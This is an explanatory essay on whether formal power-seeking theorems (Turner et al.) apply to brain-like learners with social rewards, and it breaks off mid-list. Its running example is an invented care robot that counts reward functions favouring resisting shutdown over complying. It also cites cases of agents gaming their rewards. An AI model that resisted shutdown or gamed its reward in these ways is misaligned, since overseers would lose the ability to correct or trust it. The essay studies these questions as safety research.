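# Whether formal power-seeking theorems apply to bounded, brain-like learners with social rewards

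## The question, the learner and a worked case

In AI research, power-seeking means acting to gain or keep the ability to reach one's goals. Money and information help, but an agent must first stay in operation, so much of the debate is about whether a machine would let people switch it off. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved the best-known theorems in this debate, which show that in certain environments most of the goals an agent could have make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown.

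The idealised agent in those theorems always acts optimally for its goal, which could be almost anything. A machine that learned as a brain does would differ on both points. Its knowledge, computing power and foresight would be limited, and its designers might reward it for something particular and humanlike, such as a person's happiness or approval. The theorems could be true without applying to such a machine, and Turner and colleagues left the step from optimal to learned behaviour to future work.

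People disagree about the answer partly because they disagree about where the worry comes from. Some researchers expect any sufficiently intelligent agent to seek power, whatever its goal. Others suspect that the worry only projects human instincts onto machines. Turner and colleagues wrote their paper to show that it has another source in the structure of the environment. A brain-like machine complicates this division because it might have humanlike motives by design, and human motives include both kindness and the pursuit of status.

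Philosophers have since challenged the idea on other grounds. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reports that two of them, Dmitri Gallow and David Thorstad, find no good argument that agents tend towards dangerous kinds of power-seeking. Tarsney thinks the idea contains some truth but may predict little, because without knowing an agent's goals one often cannot say which of its options gives it more power. We do know something about the goals of a machine built for social rewards, which makes prediction easier but also makes a theorem about most possible goals less obviously relevant.

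### States, actions and rewards

The theorems belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards how to act. Its standard model of decision-making is the Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. For a care robot in a nursing home, the states might include "helping a resident dress", "charging" and "off". A state is terminal if every action in it leads straight back to it, and "off" is the usual example.

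A reward function gives a number to each state. A policy is a rule saying which action the agent takes in each state. To compare policies one adds up the rewards that each would bring, counting later rewards for less:

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Here s₀ is the present state, s₁ is the next, and so on. When outcomes depend on chance, we take the average. The discount rate γ is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies reward once for each step of delay. A reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of its full value at γ = 0.5 and about nine tenths at γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 at every step, forever, adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 at γ = 0.5 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

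The sum is the policy's value, and a policy is optimal if no other has a higher value. Whether a policy is optimal depends on the environment, the reward function and the discount rate, not on whether any agent could find it. A bounded agent, with limited knowledge, computation or foresight, may fail to find an optimal policy, and its errors may be systematic. For instance, it may always overlook whatever lies more than a few steps ahead.

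### Why different goals might all favour survival

The informal argument is older than the theorems. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include protecting themselves and acquiring resources. The stock example comes from a March 2008 talk, published as a transcript in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). A robot that is turned off plays no more chess, so a robot whose goal is to play chess will rate shutdown very low and act to prevent it. The reasoning does not depend on the goal being chess. Omohundro (2016) reduced the argument to this one inference in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*.

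This depends on the robot being good at working out what serves its goal, and Omohundro also argued that it would be. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste its fuel. Competitors exploit such faults, so markets and natural selection tend to remove them. A machine that can rewrite itself would also remove faults that nobody had yet exploited. On this view, boundedness is temporary for a capable machine.

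Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, was less sure that an agent must correct every fault. An agent with inconsistent beliefs can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but one that never bets, or doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, loses little by being inconsistent and saves some thinking. If that is right, a learner could stay bounded in many respects as long as its faults do it little harm, and an argument about perfectly rational agents would not automatically come to apply to it over time.

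Bostrom also gave the general claim its name and usual wording. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that several things are useful for a wide range of final goals (those an agent values for their own sake) in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them as instrumental goals, or means to other ends. Self-preservation is one example. If an agent has a goal that extends some way into the future, it can often make success more likely by being around to act then. It therefore has a reason now to ensure that it survives, even if it places no value on its own existence.

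Two conditions in Bostrom's argument matter for a bounded learner. The agent's goal must concern the future, and the agent must recognize its instrumental reasons for acting. Bostrom says that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognize these reasons, so he focuses on machines that reason far better than any human.

Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People have good instrumental reasons to file their tax returns, for example, but no drive to do so. The distinction matters little for a chess robot, but an agent built like an animal might avoid shutdown either because something innate makes the prospect unpleasant or because it has worked out that it can't get anything done while it is off. The theorems address only the second reason.

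### A learner on the pattern of the brain

The most detailed proposal for such a machine comes from Steven Byrnes, whose *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) divides the brain into two parts. A large learning system, which includes the cortex, starts life knowing almost nothing and learns a model of the world from experience. A much smaller steering system, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired. It supplies the reward function, which makes pain bad and eating when hungry good, and includes many other drives, some of them social. Byrnes expects brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the breadth of human ability, to have the same two parts, and programmers to be able to give it whatever reward function they like.

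In technical terms the learner is a model-based, actor-critic reinforcement learner. "Model-based" means that it uses its model of the world to predict what would follow from an action before taking it. "Actor-critic" means that one part comes up with actions or plans and another estimates how good they are. On Byrnes's account a single decision goes roughly like this:

1. The learning system produces a thought, such as a plan to visit a friend.
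2. Learned predictors estimate how the steering system will respond to it.
3. The steering system takes those estimates, adds what it senses for itself (hunger, say, or pain), and settles how good the thought is.
4. A good thought persists and can guide behaviour. A bad one gives way to another thought.
5. What happens next corrects the predictors, so that later estimates improve.

An essay in the magazine Asterisk on Byrnes's work describes a scientist who blunders in front of an admired colleague and feels ashamed. Evolution cannot have wired in a response to "admired colleague", since no newborn brain contains the concept. But the predictors in step 2 can learn which patterns of thought tend to come before an innate response, and so attach that response to things no gene could specify. Social rewards could work the same way. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes,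 2026) proposes two: Sympathy Reward, which comes from thinking that a person one cares about feels good, and Approval Reward, which comes from thinking that such a person feels good about oneself.

Byrnes's learner differs from the agent in the theorems in two ways. First, reward in the MDPs that Turner and colleagues use depends on the state of the world, while in Byrnes's learner it depends partly on what the learner is thinking. Second, the agent in the theorems maximises the reward function, while in a brain-like learner reward is a training signal that shapes the learner's desires but need not match them. For example, someone who found thousands of meals rewarding because they were hungry may end up wanting to run a restaurant.

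Byrnes still thinks the reward function matters. If MuZero, a game-playing program, were given zero reward in every situation, it would make random moves forever and never develop a goal such as fighting for justice. He also does not think that a brain-like machine must seek power. In his view, instrumental convergence comes from wanting the future to turn out a certain way, especially weeks or months ahead, when there is time to benefit from having gained more options. People have such desires mixed with others, like the wish to act honestly now. Byrnes thinks brain-like machines could have a similar mixture, though nobody yet knows how to give them one.

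This account rests on two hypotheses, one about brains and one about machines. Asterisk calls the theory of the brain "far from validated in its details" but cites evidence in its favour, including a 2023 survey of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate share of its distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where a hardwired teacher would need its complexity. Byrnes acknowledges that many evolutionary psychologists would reject the idea of a cortex that starts from nothing, because they think evolution built specialised knowledge into it. As for machines, today's large language models follow a different plan, and if general intelligence turns out to look like them, Byrnes's account of the brain may have little to do with AI safety. Even then, it would still matter whether the theorems apply to bounded learners with social rewards, because people are such learners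 too.

### Useful, pursued, pursued at any cost

Bostrom's wording runs together claims that need different evidence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, pulls them apart:

- **Goal realization:** certain things, survival among them, would raise the chances of an agent's achieving its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
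- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help him achieve many of his goals. He still would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. So an agent will not necessarily pursue something just because it is useful. Agents also pursue things to different degrees. Thorstad hopes to draw his salary every month, which is far from wanting to rule the world.

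The distinction between realizing a goal and pursuing it is sound, but the example works because a human being has other desires that conflict with the robbery. Omohundro's chess robot has none. Whether a brain-like learner would have them depends on its reward function and on how training shapes the learner's desires. To make a difference, social rewards would have to give it desires that keep it from pursuing some of the actions that would help realize its goal. A kind goal is not enough by itself, because a robot devoted entirely to making people happy cannot do so while it is off, and so still has a reason to avoid being shut down.

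### The care robot

A small invented case, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, shows what each assumption contributes. Staff at a nursing home ask a care robot to switch off. If it complies, they thank it for one step, and then it stays off permanently. If it resists, they scold it for one step and then leave it alone, and it chooses one of three activities to do forever.

| State | Reward per step | What comes next |
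| --- | --- | --- |
| Thanks | 4 | Off |
| Off | 0 | Off, permanently |
| Scolding | −6 | A choice of one activity |
| Reading to residents | 1 | The same, permanently |
| Tidying | 0.5 | The same, permanently |
| Waiting in the corridor | 0.2 | The same, permanently |

Including the moment of the request, there are seven states. The reward at that moment is the same whatever the robot does, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The reward for the next step, when the robot is thanked or scolded, counts in full. The reward one step later is multiplied by γ, the next by γ², and so on. The result of every action is certain, and the staff hold no grudge and never ask again.

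Goal realization obviously holds here, because only a robot that is still running can collect the rewards of reading or tidying. Goal pursuit is an open question, because the robot may or may not resist. Whether it does depends partly on γ, since the social rewards, 4 and −6, arrive once, in the first step after the choice, while the rewards for staying on are smaller but never stop. It also depends on whether the robot foresees the activities at all and on how training has shaped its response to thanks and scolding. Catastrophic goal pursuit is impossible in this example, because the worst thing the robot can do in these seven states is refuse a request.

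## What the theorems about optimal policies prove and which environments they cover

Whether the care robot should resist depends on the rewards in its table. If the off state carried a high enough reward, the robot should comply. In the version of their paper presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021, Turner and colleagues hold the environment fixed, vary the reward function, and ask how many reward functions make each action optimal. That number depends on the structure of the environment, above all on how many different futures each action leaves open.

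### Options as visit distributions

To count futures, Turner and colleagues define each one as a visit distribution, a list of how much time a policy spends in each state, with later visits discounted. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.5 and the robot complies. It is in the request state now, which counts as 1. One step later it is thanked, which counts as 0.5. From then on it is off, which counts as 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.5. The other four states get 0. The entries always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 here.

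Multiply each entry by the reward for that state, add the results, and you have the policy's value. (The thanks count for half here because the sum starts at the request. The robot's table starts the sum one step later, which scales both choices alike and never changes which is better.)

The reward function is used only in that last multiplication. The visit distributions depend on the environment and γ, so they describe what an agent can do regardless of its reward function. When the robot receives the request, complying has one visit distribution and resisting has three, one for each activity the robot might settle on.

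If an agent can stay in either of two states, alternating between them never earns more reward than staying in the better one. The theorems can leave out "dominated" visit distributions like the one that alternating produces.

### Measuring power

An agent's optimal value shows how well it could do by one reward function. Averaging optimal value over a spread of reward functions gives a rough measure of power in the ordinary sense, the ability to achieve a range of goals. The plain average has two flaws, though. It includes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect, and it tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1. The definition of POWER, in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word, removes both:

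POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the optimal value of state s, R(s) is its reward, and the average runs over the spread of reward functions.

For the care robot, let every state's reward be an independent random draw between 0 and 1. After the staff thank the robot, it can only go to the off state. One draw averages 1/2, so the thanks state has POWER 1/2. After the scolding, the robot can pick the best of three activities. The best of three draws averages 3/4, so the scolding state has POWER 3/4. These figures hold at every γ because in both cases the robot spends the rest of its future in a single state. An action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have more POWER on average, so resisting seeks more POWER than complying.

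In a deterministic environment, an older measure, empowerment, equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states an agent can reach in a fixed number of steps. Turner and colleagues object that someone has to choose the number of steps, and that two states can get the same score even though one gives the agent more control over its route.

POWER depends on the spread of reward functions. If the spread contains only one reward function, and that function rewards only being off, the off state has as much POWER as any state can have. A general claim that survival brings power must therefore hold across a great many spreads.

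### What "most" means

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions made by reassigning its rewards among the states in every possible way. If the robot's seven states have seven different rewards, the orbit has 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040 members.

Turner and colleagues compare resisting with complying by counting reward functions within each orbit. They count the reward functions for which resisting is optimal and complying is not, then those for which complying is optimal and resisting is not. Reward functions for which both are optimal are left out. Resisting is optimal for "most" reward functions if the first count is at least as large as the second in every orbit. The same method works for probability distributions over reward functions, which is how Turner and colleagues deal with the dependence of POWER on the choice of distribution.

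This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most" in one way, because a tie counts. The theorems therefore include an extra condition under which the opposite claim fails, so the favoured action wins outright in at least some cases. It does so, for instance, whenever each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous, bounded distribution. The count also gives every reward function in an orbit equal weight, whether or not anybody would build a machine with it. This equal weighting matters a great deal once a designer has chosen a particular reward function.

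### Why the larger set wins

The proof rests on swapping rewards. In the care robot's world, exchange the reward for thanks with the reward for scolding, and the reward for being off with the reward for reading. Everything that could happen after complying now has an exact counterpart after resisting. With the rewards in the robot's table and γ at 0.5, the values come out like this:

| | Complying | Resisting |
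| --- | --- | --- |
| Original rewards | 4 | −5 |
| After the exchange | −5 | 4.5 |

The original reward function votes for complying, and its partner votes for resisting. That is no accident of the numbers. After the exchange, resisting must be worth at least what complying was worth before, since it includes a copy of the same future. Here it is worth slightly more, 4.5 against 4, because the robot can now tidy instead of reading. Complying, for its part, is now worth what resisting-and-reading was worth before, which can't exceed the old value of resisting. Together:

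resisting after ≥ complying before > resisting before ≥ complying after

So every reward function that favors complying has a partner that favors resisting. No two reward functions share a partner, because repeating the exchange restores the original. The reward functions that favor complying therefore can't outnumber those that favor resisting.

The argument does not work in reverse. If tidying has a reward of 100, resisting is optimal both before and after the exchange, because the exchange doesn't change tidying's reward. Resisting is optimal for both reward functions in pairs like this, which is why it is optimal for the majority of reward functions.

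Turner and colleagues prove this in general for sets of visit distributions. One set contains a copy of another if some relabelling that only swaps states in pairs turns every distribution in the smaller set into one in the larger. In their theorems, environmental symmetry means this kind of containment.

### Proposition 6.9: any discount rate

Suppose that the visit distributions after one action contain a copy of those after another. Proposition 6.9 then gives two results, which hold at every discount rate:

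- The action with more options tends to seek more POWER, provided that the agent cannot get back to the present state after taking the other action.
- The action with more options tends to be optimal, provided that the agent can reach the states that follow only by choosing one of these two actions (or an equivalent one) at this point.

The care robot meets all the conditions. It never sees the request again, it has only two actions, and the exchange described above supplies the copy. So at every γ and in every orbit, resisting is optimal for at least as many reward functions as complying is.

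The size of the majority depends on γ. As γ approaches 0, the robot's optimal choice depends only on whether thanks or scolding has the higher reward. If all the rewards differ, half the reward functions in the orbit give thanks the higher reward and half give it to scolding, so neither choice has a majority.

The copy is also easy to break. Visit distributions record when each state is visited, so the two branches must match step for step. Suppose the staff scold for two steps but thank for only one. Complying then passes through one state on the way to its final state, while resisting passes through two. No relabelling can turn the shorter path into the longer one, so the proposition does not apply, although the robot's situation has hardly changed. The paper describes these symmetries as hard to satisfy.

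### Theorem 6.13: average reward and shutdown

Ignoring timing gives a more widely applicable result. When an agent maximises its average reward per step over an endless future, which is the limiting case of γ = 1, a scolding of any finite length doesn't change that average. Only the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state matters. Turner and colleagues call a list of these shares a recurrent state distribution. For a robot that settles on reading, the share is 1 for reading and 0 for every other state.

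Theorem 6.13 shows that if one set of these long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, average-reward maximisers tend to end up in the larger set. The theorem requires that neither set share any states with an outcome outside both sets that could be uniquely best.

Corollary 6.14 applies this to the simplest long-run outcomes, in which the agent stays in one state forever. If an agent can be sure of reaching at least two such states, then for any given one of them, most reward functions lead the agent to end up elsewhere. If it can also be sure of reaching a third, the majority is strict for at least some orbits.

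A shutdown state fits the corollary well because it is terminal, so an agent must avoid it to end up anywhere else. The care robot has four lasting states: off, reading, tidying and waiting. If their rewards are all different, there are 24 ways to assign them. In 6 of these, the off state has the highest reward and complying is optimal. In the other 18, one of the activities has the highest reward and resisting is optimal. The proportion is the same when the rewards of all seven states are reassigned, with resisting optimal in 3,780 assignments and complying in 1,260. The rewards in the robot's table favor resisting, since reading has a reward of 1 and being off has a reward of 0.

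Thorstad, who is critical of how far such results reach, summarizes the idea as agents avoiding "1-cycles", which he defines as states that can only lead to themselves. In the paper, however, a 1-cycle is any state where the agent *can* stay, and only terminal states are impossible to leave. For example, a robot may pass through the middle of a room where it could have idled forever. The corollary covers where the robot ends up, which settles whether it ever enters a state only if that state is terminal. Thorstad also writes that it takes a very particular reward function to make an agent shut down. In the care robot's small world, one in four reward functions does so, while with a thousand activities to choose from, about one in a thousand would.

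The counting treats being off like any other lasting state. The robot also avoids ending up in the corridor for 18 of the 24 assignments, and the same is true of reading. Resisting is optimal more often because it leads to three lasting states, while complying leads to one. The result therefore depends on how finely the states are divided. Suppose that a robot that complies can choose which of four docking bays to be off in, and that reward functions can treat the bays differently. Complying now leads to four lasting states and resisting to three, so complying is optimal for four sevenths of the assignments. The paper's own Pac-Man example has a similar feature. Each "game over" state shows the final position on the board, so there are many such states, and the result is only that most reward functions make it optimal not to die *immediately*.

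One critic took this point to its extreme in a long online exchange with Turner about the paper. Any environment becomes a tree if the description of each state includes a log of all past actions. If each state also offers the same number of actions, and rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, all states have equal POWER. The theorems remain true of that tree, but they no longer show that optimal policies tend to favor survival. Anyone who uses them to argue that real agents will avoid shutdown must therefore defend the assumption that an agent's goals distinguish many ways of being on and few ways of being off. This seems reasonable for most goals that people would give a machine, but the theorems don't prove it.

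Tarsney avoids part of this framework by using finite decision trees in which an agent may value the final outcomes in any way. The MDP setting is narrower, with finitely many states, an infinite time horizon, and rewards attached to states.

### When seeking power is a detour

Optimal policies do not seek POWER by definition, as a small counterexample from Turner and colleagues shows. An agent can go north to a state with POWER 3/4 or north-east to a state with POWER 2/3. Rewards are again drawn at random between 0 and 1, and γ is 1. Every long-run outcome worth having from the north-eastern state is also available from the northern one, yet going north is optimal with probability only 1/3, and going north-east with probability 2/3.

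The reason is that POWER is a kind of mean, while the probability that an action is optimal depends on how many reward functions favor it. The extra options in the north raise the mean. But most reward functions have their best outcome among those available in the north-east, and for them going north is a detour. Similarly, a general degree keeps more careers open than a nursing course, but it is a waste of time for somebody who wants to be a nurse.

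This limits what one can conclude from measuring POWER alone. However, the authors also describe a fork in the road, where two actions lead to non-overlapping sets of long-run outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. At a fork, for an average-reward maximiser, the action with more outcomes tends both to seek POWER and to be optimal. The care robot faces such a fork. The authors think forks are reasonably common wherever actions are irreversible, but they don't prove this.

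### Chance, cycles and reversible moves

The same critic complained that readers had to absorb some twenty definitions before they could tell which environments the theorems covered, and listed environments that the theorems did not cover. Turner agreed that the conditions needed a clearer explanation but rejected most of the criticism. The objections are specific enough to check against the paper.

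The most serious objection concerns chance. Turner and colleagues use Pac-Man to illustrate Corollary 6.14, and the critic asked what happens if a ghost moves at random. The ghost's position is part of the state, so a living player can no longer be sure of reaching any particular final position. The critic is right that the corollary then does not apply, because it requires that certainty. The critic's further claim, that the theorems generally fail in environments with chance, is too strong because the mathematics allows for chance, but it is a fair warning about practice. Turner and colleagues concede that "irregular stochasticity" can make the similarity condition hard to satisfy.

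Whether the conclusion fails along with the condition is a separate question, and the care robot shows that it can go either way.

- **The staff usually win.** After a refusal, the staff force the robot off nine times in ten. Resisting now leads to a mixture of outcomes, of which the single outcome of complying has no copy, so Theorem 6.13 does not apply. But the tenth time the robot still gets its favourite activity, and on average reward it has lost nothing by trying. Resisting remains optimal for 18 of the 24 assignments.
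- **The staff choose the activity.** After a refusal the robot stays on, but the staff pick its activity at random, each with the same probability. The robot must now compare the off state with the average of the three activities. With the rewards in its table (0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1), resisting is optimal for 12 of the 24 assignments and complying for the other 12. The tendency has vanished.

These two cases depend on whether the robot still has a choice despite the randomness. Even the theorem still holds when the randomness is regular. For example, if the weather varies at random and each lasting state has a wet and a dry version, every outcome splits in the same proportions, so the relabelling still works.

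The critic also objected that the theorems may not apply in environments with cycles, meaning routines that take the agent round several states and back again. The theorems can handle cycles, and the paper's running example contains some, but each cycle they compare needs a matching one. A routine that divides its time equally between two states can only be a copy of another routine that does so. This is usually not a problem for shutdown, which is a single state and needs only one other single state for its copy. But if the care robot has to recharge after every spell of work, each activity alternates with charging. The off state is then the only one the robot can stay in, so the corollary no longer applies.

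Without the symmetry, resisting is still optimal with probability 5/8, down from 3/4, if the rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. But the claim about every orbit no longer holds. If the rewards −100, 0, 8, 10 and 11 are assigned to the off state, charging and the three activities in all 120 ways, complying is optimal in 66 cases and resisting in 54. The single very low reward is enough to tip the balance, because when it falls on charging, the robot can avoid it only by being off. The objection therefore has some force, though survival may still usually be optimal when rewards are drawn uniformly.

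In another of the critic's examples, a car on a one-way street, the optimal action is again often not the one that preserves more power. The car can stop forever at any of five points or drive on to the next, and the last point represents shutdown. With random rewards and γ at 1, stopping at the first point preserves a POWER of 5/6, against 4/5 for driving on. Yet driving on is optimal in four cases out of five, because the best point probably lies ahead. Turner replied that most policies that maximise average reward still avoid the last point, which is what the theorem is about. The critic and Turner are both correct. Theorem 6.13 covers where average-reward maximisers end up, and the authors warn that it does not determine the actions they take on the way.

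The theorems can still apply where an agent can take reversible actions, contrary to the remaining objection. The part of Proposition 6.9 about POWER rules out a return only after the action with *fewer* options. If the care robot could go back from reading to the moment of the request, both of the proposition's conclusions would still hold, because it still could not return from being off. The objection is right about ordinary movement. A robot that steps left can usually step right again, so neither step meets the condition. But a reversible step also gives up very little POWER. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of the rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the limit is 0.01.

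If the nursing home switched its robot off every evening and on again every morning, the off state would not be terminal, so the corollary would not apply. The argument for avoiding shutdown is strongest when the agent has reason to think the shutdown is permanent.

Turner and the critic also argued about a vase, but they seem to have been answering different questions. The paper suggests that optimal policies tend not to break a vase immediately, because a robot with an intact vase can still break it later. The critic pointed out that swapping "intact" and "broken" throughout turns every reward function that favors keeping the vase into one that favors breaking it, and that many others favor neither. This is right about the vase's eventual fate under average reward, where equally many reward functions favor each outcome. Turner replied that the claim concerned only the next step. The theorem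 therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent that keeps the option of breaking the vase will never use it.

### People who react

In all these models, people are a fixed part of the environment. The care robot's staff follow a fixed rule, whereas real staff would remember a refusal. They might call a technician or warn the night shift, and their response would depend on what they expected the robot to do next. An MDP can include some of this by adding people's memories and moods to the states, but that introduces the kind of irregular randomness that spoils the copies. A relabelling would have to match people's behaviour towards a robot that had defied them with their behaviour towards one that had obeyed, and the two seem very unlikely ever to match step for step.

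Average reward makes this less damaging than it looks, because only lasting reactions count. If the staff always responded to a refusal by locking the robot in a cupboard for good, resisting would lead to one lasting state, just as complying does, and the vote would be a tie. So people partly decide the shape of the environment, from which the theorems derive their conclusion. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that average-reward maximisers "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible".

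An MDP has only one decision-maker, but a proper treatment of social settings needs a definition of power for several. Stavrianos's *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a project that Turner supervised, provides one. Each player's goal is drawn at random from a distribution that every player knows, and all players act at once. A player's POWER is the highest reward they could expect, averaged over their possible goals, if the others kept their current strategies. The definition measures a player's power given the other players' strategies, rather than given a state of the world.

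The main result concerns constant-sum games, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. The players' POWER adds up to at least the fixed total, and to exactly that total only at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody could do better by changing strategy alone. Any POWER above the total comes from mistakes that opponents could exploit, and better play removes it. For example, suppose two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If both always play heads, the player who wants a match is already winning, and the other could win by switching to tails. Each has a POWER of 1, which makes 2 in a game whose rewards add up to 0. If both choose at random with equal chances, neither can gain by switching, and each has a POWER of 0.

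Stavrianos infers a general principle, power-scarcity: as agents become more skilled, one agent's gain in power tends to come at another's expense. One commenter found the theorem almost obvious, but thought better of it after seeing why the sum can exceed the total. A greater limitation for the present question is that the theorem covers only single-move games between players whose interests are completely opposed. It therefore excludes exchanges in which an agent makes a request, sees the reaction and asks again. For players with identical rewards, Stavrianos suspects that each can have as much power as if the others were working for them. A robot that gains when the residents are happy falls between these two cases, and the plan to look for a theorem that covers it has not yet produced one.

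The single-agent theorems do not fill the gap either. Turner and colleagues conjecture that at γ close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, but they say they do not yet understand formally if, when or why seeking POWER disempowers anyone else. Their results hold for optimal policies in fully observable finite MDPs. They expect the main conclusions to carry over to other settings, but state that they have not mathematically proved that superintelligent AI agents would seek power. Turner and Tadepalli begin *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* with the same two limits: the real world is not fully observable, and trained agents need not be even approximately optimal.

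A later version of the original paper, partly reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, adds a footnote about the further assumption that a reward function reasonably describes the goals of the agent trained on it. According to the footnote, this is roughly true in some cases, such as a chess program rewarded only for winning, and false in others.

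## From most reward functions to one chosen reward function

As Turner and colleagues point out, the theorems still hold when an agent's reward function is known, since a distribution over reward functions can consist of just one. But the theorems describe the known function's orbit, so the nursing home can't use them to find out whether its robot will resist. The orbit contains 5,040 reward functions, 3,780 of which make resisting optimal under average reward, and the robot has only one of the 5,040. To find out what that one makes optimal, the nursing home has to compare the rewards directly. Reading has a reward of 1 and being off has a reward of 0, so resisting is optimal under average reward.

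If those two rewards are exchanged, so that being off has a reward of 1 and reading has a reward of 0, the robot should comply. But the orbit is the same set of 5,040 reward functions, so the theorems give the same count for both robots.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that designers may be likelier to specify some members of an orbit than others, although the count weights them all equally. At the end of the paper, they write that without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to make power-seeking optimal wherever their conditions hold, but that we do have prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add, without argument, that reward functions without bad power-seeking may still be hard to specify. Much of the later dispute depends on that claim.

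### Could the robot easily have had other rewards?

Thorstad calls the gap between counting reward functions and explaining what one agent does "the motivational inertness of involution". An involution is a relabelling that swaps states in pairs. An agent that values being off at 3, the best state in one room at 2 and the best state in a second room at 1 will shut itself down. If the 3 and the 1 were swapped, it would go to the second room instead. But the agent acts on the values it has, so the fact that they could be rearranged gives it no reason to do anything.

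The count might still matter if an agent that accepts shutdown could easily have had one of the rearranged reward functions, had its designers made slightly different choices. Most of those reward functions favor survival, so if we build many such agents, we should expect many of them to resist shutdown. Thorstad thinks this is the most natural reading of the argument, but denies that it works for agents that can learn values reasonably well and whose training is reasonably well chosen.

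Thorstad's example is a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Thorstad values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Different parents and genes might have changed those numbers somewhat, but would not easily have reversed their order. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 raises the share of permutations of these values that favor some crime from one half to three quarters, but hardly changes the chance that Thorstad commits one.

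The care robot example shows how much unequal weights can matter. With equal weights, one assignment in four favors being off, so the odds of complying are 1 to 3. Suppose careful design makes each assignment that favors being off more likely relative to the rest. If it makes them 3 times as likely, the odds become even. If it makes them 12 times as likely, the odds become 12 to 3, or 4 to 1 in favor of complying.

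With a thousand activities, the same factor of 12 would leave the odds that the robot ranks being off first at 12 to 1,000. Whether the factor would stay at 12 depends on how the designers work, which the theorems don't determine. If the designers have a method that makes the robot rank being off first whenever the staff ask, and the method works four times out of five, the odds are 4 to 1 however many activities there are. The moral upbringing Thorstad describes seems to work this way. But if the designers must set each activity's reward separately, and each has a 1% chance of ending up above the reward for being off, the robot complies 97% of the time with three activities and about once in 23,000 times with a thousand.

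Good intentions can also push the odds the other way. If a nursing home buys a robot to read and tidy, the robot's designers will naturally reward reading and tidying. They may think of the off state only as time when no work gets done and give it 0, as in the table. If that habit made assignments favoring the off state 12 times *less* likely, the odds would be 1 to 36. So one has to know whether the designers had shutdown in mind, not just that they tried to specify a good reward function.

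### Is a safe reward function hard to specify?

Thorstad (2024) made an earlier version of the argument in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objecting to what the paper calls designer neutrality. A result that assumes almost nothing about designers shows at most that they need to use some judgment. Anyone who claims that choosing the right reward function is difficult has to show it.

There is some evidence that it is difficult to choose a reward function that produces the intended behavior. Thorstad cites two well-known cases. An agent that lost reward for every visibly dry tomato plant learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the red block's height when it let go, and it stood the block on end instead. Thorstad accepts that such mistakes happen but doubts that they become large enough to cause a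 catastrophe. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everybody with tumors to speed up a search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

Neither kind of evidence settles much about the care robot. The failures come from simple systems, as Thorstad says. The refusal shows that a language model can recognize a bad plan when a user describes it, but not what a machine would do if its reward function favored that plan. Refusing to switch off is also a much less conspicuous mistake than infecting humanity, so a designer could easily overlook it in a robot that otherwise behaves well.

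Turner tried to show mathematically that agents would still tend to seek power if their reward functions were simple. The argument uses a simplicity prior, which bases each reward function's probability on the length of the shortest computer program that computes it, with each extra bit halving the probability. Adding code that swaps the right states turns any program for a reward function that favors being off into a program for one that favors staying on. If the added code takes *k* bits, the reward functions that favor staying on together have at least 1/2ᵏ of the total probability of those that favor being off.

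This guarantee is much weaker than it seems. The guaranteed fraction is about a thousandth if *k* is 10, and less than one part in 10³⁰ if *k* is 100. One commenter pointed out that the added code has to describe the whole environment and check which swaps work, which could take far more than 100 bits. Turner had already argued that the true fraction is probably much higher, because many swaps work and many reward functions that favor survival are themselves simple. That is plausible, but the proof doesn't establish it. Turner now rejects the speculation in the essay that presented the argument, but stands by its technical explanations.

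### Knowing nothing about an agent's goals

Another reply to Thorstad is that equal weights reasonably represent ignorance. If we had no idea what an agent wanted, we would have no reason to think it preferred one outcome to another. Tarsney develops this idea for an agent moving through a finite decision tree of choices and chance events. The agent's utility function gives each final outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by the outcomes' probabilities.

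Tarsney places three conditions on the probability distribution from which the utility function comes:

- It is symmetric, so swapping utilities between outcomes never changes how likely an assignment is.
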